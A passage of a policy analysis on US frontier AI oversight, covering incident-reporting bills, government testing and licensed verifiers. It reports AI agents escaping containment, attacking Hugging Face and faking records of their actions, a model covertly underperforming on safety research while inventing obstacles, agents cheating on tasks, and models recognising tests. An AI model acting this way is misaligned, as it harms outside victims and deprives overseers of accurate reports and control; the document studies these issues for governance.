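The worry that detailed rules will go out of date is better founded. A year ago, a ban on direct internet access during hacking tests might have seemed strict, yet OpenAI's July tests would have complied with it. But a law that required only "adequate" containment would encourage the same vague promises that Stelling and colleagues found in safety frameworks.

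Congress could instead use the statute to set the requirements least likely to become outdated, including the named officer, the unalterable logs and the principle that no single failure may let an agent escape. The Commerce Department could set the technical details by regulation and revise them in its yearly review of the rules for frameworks. Under the July bill, the department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made that organisation's methods obsolete. It could also update the rules between reviews, and would probably need to after another incident like the one in July.

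## Reporting incidents to government

Officials can revise their rules after an incident only if they hear about it. No federal law required OpenAI to tell the government about the July attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face learned of it from its own security alerts. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

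### Which events count

The FRONTIER Act, the main U.S. House of Representatives bill, would make developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes a copy.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

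California's SB 53 lists the same reportable incidents, except that access to the weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it to California unless the copy caused a death or injury.

A second federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has a much longer list, which covers dangerous abilities as well as events. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. A developer would have to report a model that could materially speed up attacks on important software, help someone make a biological weapon, or automate AI research. Anthropic would probably have had to report Claude Mythos Preview for its hacking skill, even if nothing had gone wrong. The Commerce Department would decide which models the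 bill covers, based on their abilities or other thresholds.

| Law or bill | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four events above, but access to weights and loss of control only if they cause death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to an authority such as the police |
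| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The four events above, with or without injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Commerce Department; urgent cases go to law enforcement |
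| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights and credible attempts at it, dangerous abilities, near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | Commerce Department |

Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two state laws. A company that has signed the EU's code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. It then sends updates and a final report.

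The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. The term could cover any model that leaves its sandbox, or only a model that its developer can no longer stop. A company embarrassed by an escape will prefer the narrower reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. It compares the problem with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

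### The July attack under each definition

On 5 July, OpenAI staff found signs that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July.

OpenAI probably had nothing to report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents tried to fake records of their own actions, but these were small, obvious trials, and it is hard to argue that they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If they did, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report them, or until 4 August if it discovered them on 20 July. The conclusion would be the same under New York's definition.

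OpenAI's reporting duty in Europe is less clear. The agents took over administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems, which looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. As a signatory, OpenAI would have to report such a breach to the AI Office within five days, or by 25 July if the count starts on 20 July. The EU's duties, however, apply to models on the European market. These include GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used, but perhaps not the unreleased research model behind most of the activity.

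The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because agents that break into another company's servers are hard to describe as under control. The deadline is less certain, because the 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If they started on 20 July, the report was due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. If they started on 5 July, it was due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and a report on 21 July would have been 13 days late, at a cost of up to $13 million. The bill could therefore have given the government an early warning or only a report of what was already public, depending on what "loss of control" means.

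The OpenAI agents' attack on another company was probably reportable under Moran's bill, by 27 July if OpenAI first had grounds on 20 July to believe it had happened. The bill excludes behaviour that a developer provokes solely through a test designed to provoke it, if the behaviour is weak evidence of how the model acts in real use. Nobody designed OpenAI's test to provoke an attack on another company, though OpenAI could point out that it had set the agents a hacking test with the filters off, and that its models were far less likely to attack outside systems with its public products' safeguards in place.

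According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed containment rules in response to the July attack. These rules could settle the definition of loss of control by basing it on events that staff can observe, namely a model entering a network or account it has no permission to use, or continuing to run after someone orders it to stop. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July at the latest.

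### Near misses

Trahan's November update to the FRONTIER Act would add near misses, incidents affecting critical infrastructure, and events that a developer should have known about.

The case for reporting near misses comes largely from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while descending towards Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

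Moran's bill already contains a workable definition of a near miss. It is a case in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. Suppose a chatbot gives complete instructions for a nerve agent to someone who only wanted to see whether it would. The developer must report this, because the safeguards failed and only the user's good intentions prevented harm. If a filter had blocked the answer, it would not count as a near miss. This definition keeps the number of reports down, but officials would not hear about attacks that got past every safeguard except the last.

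Adding critical infrastructure would cover harm well below the bill's catastrophic thresholds. An agent that shut down a regional power company for a day might cause no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, but other utilities would need to know how it got in.

The "should have known" standard deals with a perverse incentive in the July text. If the reporting period starts only when a developer learns of an incident, a company that does not read its logs has little to report. Under the new standard, officials could ask what a competent developer would have noticed, using other companies' monitoring as a benchmark. OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning, so a company that ran nothing similar in 2027 would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

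### What officials do with a report

The FRONTIER Act offers much less once a report arrives. Unless the department asks for more by regulation, a report needs only the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use, which a company could cover in three sentences. The new Under Secretary for AI Security must review every report from a developer, but officials could meet that duty just by reading it. The reporting section gives them no power to subpoena records and does not require them to warn the victim or other developers.

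Government can also learn of risks at the largest developers through independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers have no IVO, so officials would depend on the developer's own account or a tip from the public.

It is also unclear how soon the new office could do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line among its definitions, yet would require it to set up the reporting system and write several sets of rules within 180 days. The June draft would have sent reports to CAISI instead, according to the Washington Examiner. CAISI already tests frontier models, so it would have started with some staff who could understand the reports.

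Moran's bill would give the Commerce Department stronger tools, letting officials inspect records, subpoena witnesses and order corrective action, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. The department would have to pass the most urgent reports to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, and the rest within 30 days. Moran said the bill would ensure that the government "has the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). He also described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to a second PYMNTS article citing Reuters. But subpoenas and reports to Congress won't help the next victim unless someone at the department is also responsible for passing on warnings.

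Investigating why an incident happened is a separate task from reporting it. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel evidence. The United States set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022 under an executive order. The board could not compel testimony, but in 2024 it published a detailed account of how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese intrusions at American telephone companies. A bipartisan bill from November would create a board covering both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board set up by statute would be harder for a later administration to abolish.

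### Confidentiality and protection from blame

American pilots report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976 in response to the Virginia crash and receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA, which runs the system, cannot punish pilots and removes names before sharing anything. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

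The FRONTIER Act keeps incident reports confidential by limiting access to staff who need to see them, but it does not protect developers from blame for what they report. State attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports can also sue the developer for breaking the Act's transparency rules. A report about an escape may well reveal that the developer ignored its own safety framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to read the Act's definitions narrowly and put as little as possible in the report.

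Moran's bill goes to the other extreme, much as the 2022 cyber law does. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use it to respond to a danger, and prosecutors could build a case from other evidence. The cyber law, unlike Moran's bill, also gives companies an incentive to report, because if a company stays silent and the government has to subpoena the facts, officials may give them to regulators and prosecutors. Whether any of this makes companies more candid is still unknown, because the government has been slow to finish the cyber law's reporting rules.

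Aviation's compromise seems better than either bill. Congress could protect companies that promptly report near misses and honest mistakes, but deny protection when someone is hurt or the company hides the event. However, immunity removes a pilot's main fear, which is losing a licence, while an AI company may worry more about bad publicity, losing customers and a falling share price. In that case, strict confidentiality would encourage candour more than immunity from fines would.

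### Too few reports and too many

Companies have hidden incidents even when they faced severe penalties. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a theft of data on 57 million people. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 and called the payment a reward for finding a software flaw. An AI developer can avoid reporting in subtler ways, such as deciding that a model's escape was a bug in the sandbox, or leaving that decision to a junior engineer who has never read the law. A law should state that a company counts as knowing whatever its junior staff know, including on-call staff like those who let OpenAI's June test continue.

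The opposite problem is a flood of trivial reports. Moran's bill covers any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around its safeguards, with no minimum level of seriousness. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 includes such an attempt:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year

Each incident would need a detailed description within seven days. Officials could not read every report carefully and might leave an important one unread. The bill does tell the Commerce Department to minimize ambiguity and duplication. The department could ask for a monthly count of minor attempts, with a few examples, and keep the seven-day deadline for cases in which a model succeeded.

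The burden on developers seems manageable, because they already investigate serious incidents for their own sake and the FRONTIER Act requires few details. But the Washington Examiner reported that some in the industry objected to the data-sharing requirements in the June draft. Their objection is stronger if a company must report one event to several governments on different forms and timetables. A shared form would remove much of that extra work without preempting any state's law.

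### Employees who report

When a company decides not to report an incident, officials may hear of it only from an employee. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers across the AI industry and stopped employers from making staff sign those rights away. The FRONTIER Act dropped the protections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected.

The bill lets any "member of the public", which includes employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence, but nothing in it stops a company from firing an employee who does so. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

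State law fills only part of the gap. California's protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a message board used by escaped agents might not qualify. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and much alarming behaviour currently breaks no law. Congress could restore the June draft's language with a short amendment, and should add a duty to review reports from employees. These changes would cost the government little and make every other reporting duty harder to evade.

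### What other companies and the public learn

The public has learned very little from official reporting so far. SB 53 has been in force since January, but California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. No state or federal agency has published totals, and no penalty for a missing report has become public. Outsiders know about the July attack only through Hugging Face, OpenAI and the researchers OpenAI invited in.

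The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress and the president from 2028, with anonymized, aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which company a detailed account described, so the summaries would probably be vague. A yearly report would also come too late to warn a developer whose agents were about to exploit a weakness that another company had already reported.

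Two smaller bills could help companies learn from one another. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme, run by the standards agency NIST, to collect reports of AI flaws in a national database. A flaw can be worth reporting before it causes an incident, for example when a researcher finds a hidden instruction that hijacks several companies' agents. Software companies have used a similar public list, CVE, since 1999. The database would also give developers common definitions, which the mandatory laws badly need. But because reporting would be voluntary, the database would be a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

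The other bill, H.R. 9914, concerns exchanges between companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but antitrust law makes company lawyers cautious. Republican Bob Latta introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, with Obernolte and Trahan among the co-sponsors. The bill refers to the freedom of information law and to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The 2015 Act let companies exchange technical details of cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law and kept what they gave the government out of public records. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same title. Their amendment,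 printed in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments*, takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 Act. Both proposals seem designed to extend similar protection to AI developers.

H.R. 9914 also cites a defence procurement statute that lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "covered nations", so foreign attackers are evidently a main concern. Developers need to share information about their own models' behaviour as freely as information about foreign attacks. Every company that runs groups of agents would benefit from a warning about fake approvals like the one in July, whether or not a foreign government was involved.

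Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even without a new law, the antitrust agencies could extend any guidance on distillation to incident reports, and NIST could start work on common definitions.

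## Government testing and independent audits

Officials learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong. To find problems earlier, someone has to test what a model can do and check whether the developer's safeguards work. Developers do most of this work themselves, and in the United States outsiders take part mainly by invitation.

### How a government test works

Government testing begins with an agreement on access to a developer's models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in the United States in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute could test major new models before and after release but had no power to block a release.

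Officials then choose the tests, concentrating on abilities that could cause mass harm, especially where government knows things that companies don't. A company can hire microbiologists, but only people with security clearances can compare a model's advice with classified research on biological weapons.

Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested it on hacking, biology and software development. The US institute gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 18, including three cryptography problems that none of the older models tested had solved. The best of those older models solved 14.

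Such a score shows the least that a model can do. Suppose a model can break into a system on 5% of its attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A tester with a few days may not have time to make the 100 attempts that a determined attacker can make. Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and time to build the tools a skilled attacker would use.

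Test results go to the developer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the two flaws could take over the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But under a voluntary agreement, a company may ignore a bad result and release the model.

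ARI has described how a mandatory test might work at an imaginary company called Unicorn. Unicorn tells the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Federal examiners who work at the company all year already know about the model. A separate team from a national laboratory then arrives. Each specialist on the team tests for one kind of danger at every developer, so the team can compare companies, which no company can do itself.

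### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI is far too small for that role. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for testing at defence research centres would cost three to seven times CAISI's annual budget in its first year.

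CAISI has also had an unstable year. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the bills in Congress still use the old name.

The White House has meanwhile taken closer control of CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could bring CAISI more influence and money, but critics told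 the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

Outsiders can no longer judge that for themselves because CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. Its earlier reports were useful. For example, its estimate of how far DeepSeek lags has informed debates on export controls and open weights. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

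The British institute, founded in 2023, is in a stronger position. By late 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The report pools results from many models, so it shows how fast abilities are growing but not how safe a particular product is. The institute has no legal right to test models, so a developer that disliked its findings could withhold its next model.

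### Voluntary tests and proposed laws

The American system is formally voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, some companies give the government 30 days to review a model before release. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for these evaluations in August but decided not to publish it. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in October, when Democrats pressed the administration for answers.

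Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify secrecy about the rules on which companies take part, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Representative Lori Trahan called current federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

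The system may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Officials used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, which gives companies good reason to cooperate.

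Several bills would put testing on a legal footing.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency and CAISI | Up to 30 days before release | In force, voluntary |
| AI Safety Board bill | A new federal board | From 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Before release | Introduced in September 2025 |
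| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Continuously, with reports at least every six months | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Before release, which needs approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use or release | Discussion draft |

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the bill for an AI Safety Board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The Senate therefore never voted, and the episode gives little indication of how many senators support the idea. Cruz can still object to a similar request in the new Congress.

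Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already handles very dangerous secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to supply whatever officials asked for, possibly including training data and weights. No one could release such a model without taking part, and a violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that took part could still release a model after an alarming test result. Officials would use what they learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

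The newest bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any that are unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. None of the newest bills would override stronger state laws. They include Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor.

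Some large companies now want compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of models that define the frontier before their release, along with company tests and outside assessments. In September OpenAI backed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Since the companies and Cantwell broadly favour testing, the main dispute is over who should do it and what power the results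 should have.

### Licensed verifiers and who pays them

The FRONTIER Act leaves testing to independent verification organisations (IVOs). King prefers this to writing technical standards into a statute, because the methods can change without a new law. An organisation applying to become an IVO would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new models. The department could license it only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the organisation was independent of the AI industry.

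The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out a strict timetable for each assessment:

1. The IVO sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
2. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to each recommended correction.
3. Within another seven days the IVO gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
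4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines a favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to tell the department. It must also disclose any limits the developer placed on its access.

The bill's weak point is that it doesn't penalize a developer for ignoring a recommendation. It has penalties only for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misleading the department. The department could make some corrections compulsory by regulation, and Congress should require that in the bill.

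The developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of oversight, welcomed "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office. Competition could lower prices and improve methods, but it could also reward leniency, because a developer can replace a strict verifier with an easier one. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

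For the simpler yearly audit, the bill bans any financial interest between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the result. It has no equivalent ban for IVOs, but it requires the department to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

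That threat matters because victims could rarely sue. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity also covers gross negligence, which fits badly with Freedman's hope for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

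A field experiment in India suggests a better way to arrange audits. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also polluted less.

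Congress could copy this by charging the largest developers a fee and letting the Commerce Department assign the IVOs. The July bill already allows the repeat measurements by letting the department order a further assessment "to reproduce or validate" an earlier one. The lesson may not fully apply to AI, because a judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder to check than a pollution reading, but that difficulty makes it even more important who does the assessment.

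Finding enough verifiers is a separate problem. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the July bill but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that OpenAI's plan for a federal framework relies on tests and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop.

The bill's deadlines allow for some of this. If it became law on 1 February 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 31 July. Even if the department licensed an IVO that day, the largest developers would have until 31 July 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until January 2029.

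### Resident examiners and a hazard scale

Other proposals would put federal employees inside the companies. An unsigned paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), compares them to the examiners who oversee big banks and nuclear power plants. The federal employees would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while the company was still building a model. Their authority would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions.

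When OpenAI's staff first found the agents' message board in May, a resident examiner could have asked who was responsible and whether the agents could still reach the internet. But OpenAI's own experts missed the significance of the warnings, and an outsider might have too. The best argument for examiners is that they have no product to release or training run to protect.

Examiners who spend years in one company can come to see things its way, so bank regulators move examiners between institutions. The government would also need enough examiners. Placing ten at each of six companies would cost $15 million a year at $250,000 per examiner, which is 1.5 times CAISI's entire budget and doesn't include the cost of testing.

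The November paper also proposes a common standard for examiners. Federal health, defence and intelligence agencies would work with NIST and the national laboratories to define hazard levels for AI. Each level would require specific safeguards, much as a biological laboratory's level determines its airlocks and protective suits. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

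A scale like this would fill a gap in most of the laws and bills. Under SB 53, each developer decides when a model is dangerous and what protection it needs. With a common scale, a law could, for example, require RAND's SL3 for a model that can guide a beginner through an attack on a company's network, and SL4 for one that can guide a beginner through an attack on a well-defended power grid.

Defining the levels would be hard. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can check, but nobody can measure a model's danger so directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their models are safe, finds it unclear which hazardous events to look for in a frontier model. A badly specified goal, for instance, might count as a hazard in every model or only in one that is superintelligent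 and scheming against its developer.

Six months seems enough to develop a first version of a government scale for rating models on hacking and biological weapons, where testers have several years of experience, but not on loss of control. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a narrower scale. It would grade jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use. Each grade would apply to a single flaw in a model's safeguards, whereas the government scale would rate the whole model.

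### What outside reviewers can find

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or training in good behaviour. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

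That reassurance is fragile because limits on ability disappear as models improve. The review also shows why access matters. Anthropic gave METR examples withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviewers can do some work without special access. Gray Swan, a security start-up, tests new models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on 25 ordinary tasks. In early December the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers and regulators can use this comparison straight away. But Gray Swan tests models when they are released, so its tracker does not cover models that companies keep for internal use.

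A deeper problem is that a model may not show testers what it can do. OpenAI reported a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and did not say it was holding back. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two versions.

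The drop coincided with ethical doubts from the model. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

A government tester could easily miss a gap between 10% and 16%. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 490 graded items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The American test of o1 used 40 hacking challenges. Testers would also have to suspect the problem before they thought to run two versions. Otherwise they would record that the model was not very good at the task.

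Models can often recognise when they are being tested, which is a separate issue from OpenAI's finding about the kind of work. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

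Testers can take several precautions against a model that hides dangerous abilities during tests. They can build tests from real tasks and compare the results with logs of ordinary use. They can briefly train a copy of the model on the dangerous task, which tends to bring out an ability the model has been hiding. They can also study the activity inside the network for signs that the model recognises a test. All of these methods need much more access than a chat window gives, so a law that grants testers "access" should list them. Finding a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than finding none, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. Even with these precautions, a test that finds no dangerous ability is not conclusive.

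### The dispute over a yardstick

A rule that tightens as models improve needs a way to measure that improvement. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

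Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's surprise, in bits, is −log₂ p. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three consecutive tokens, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

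The measure is attractive because it is a single number that takes little computation, and an official can calculate it on text that no developer has seen. It also improves fairly predictably with training computation, so a company can tell in advance when a planned model is likely to reach a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so a model can become a much better hacker without its perplexity falling. A company at the limit could put its computation into reinforcement learning instead.

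Even an honest comparison of perplexity can mislead, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total surprise of 750 bits. One splits the page into 250 tokens, so its average is 3 bits per token and its perplexity is 8. The other uses 200 longer tokens, so its average is 3.75 bits and its perplexity is about 13.5. Measuring surprise per character would remove this difference, but it would not answer Kaplan's larger objections.

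Kaplan argues convincingly against using perplexity as the only measure. Perplexity could still serve as an early signal, alongside tests of hacking, biology and AI research that measure the abilities governments worry about. Legislators may soon have to choose a measure, because the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities". Those bounds would need a numerical measure, and the companies whose models they would restrain are currently proposing the candidates.

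### Delay and leaked secrets

Developers' most common objection to testing before release is that it costs time. If American models lead the best Chinese and open-weight ones by about eight months, a 45-day wait uses up a good part of the lead:

45 ÷ 240 ≈ 19%

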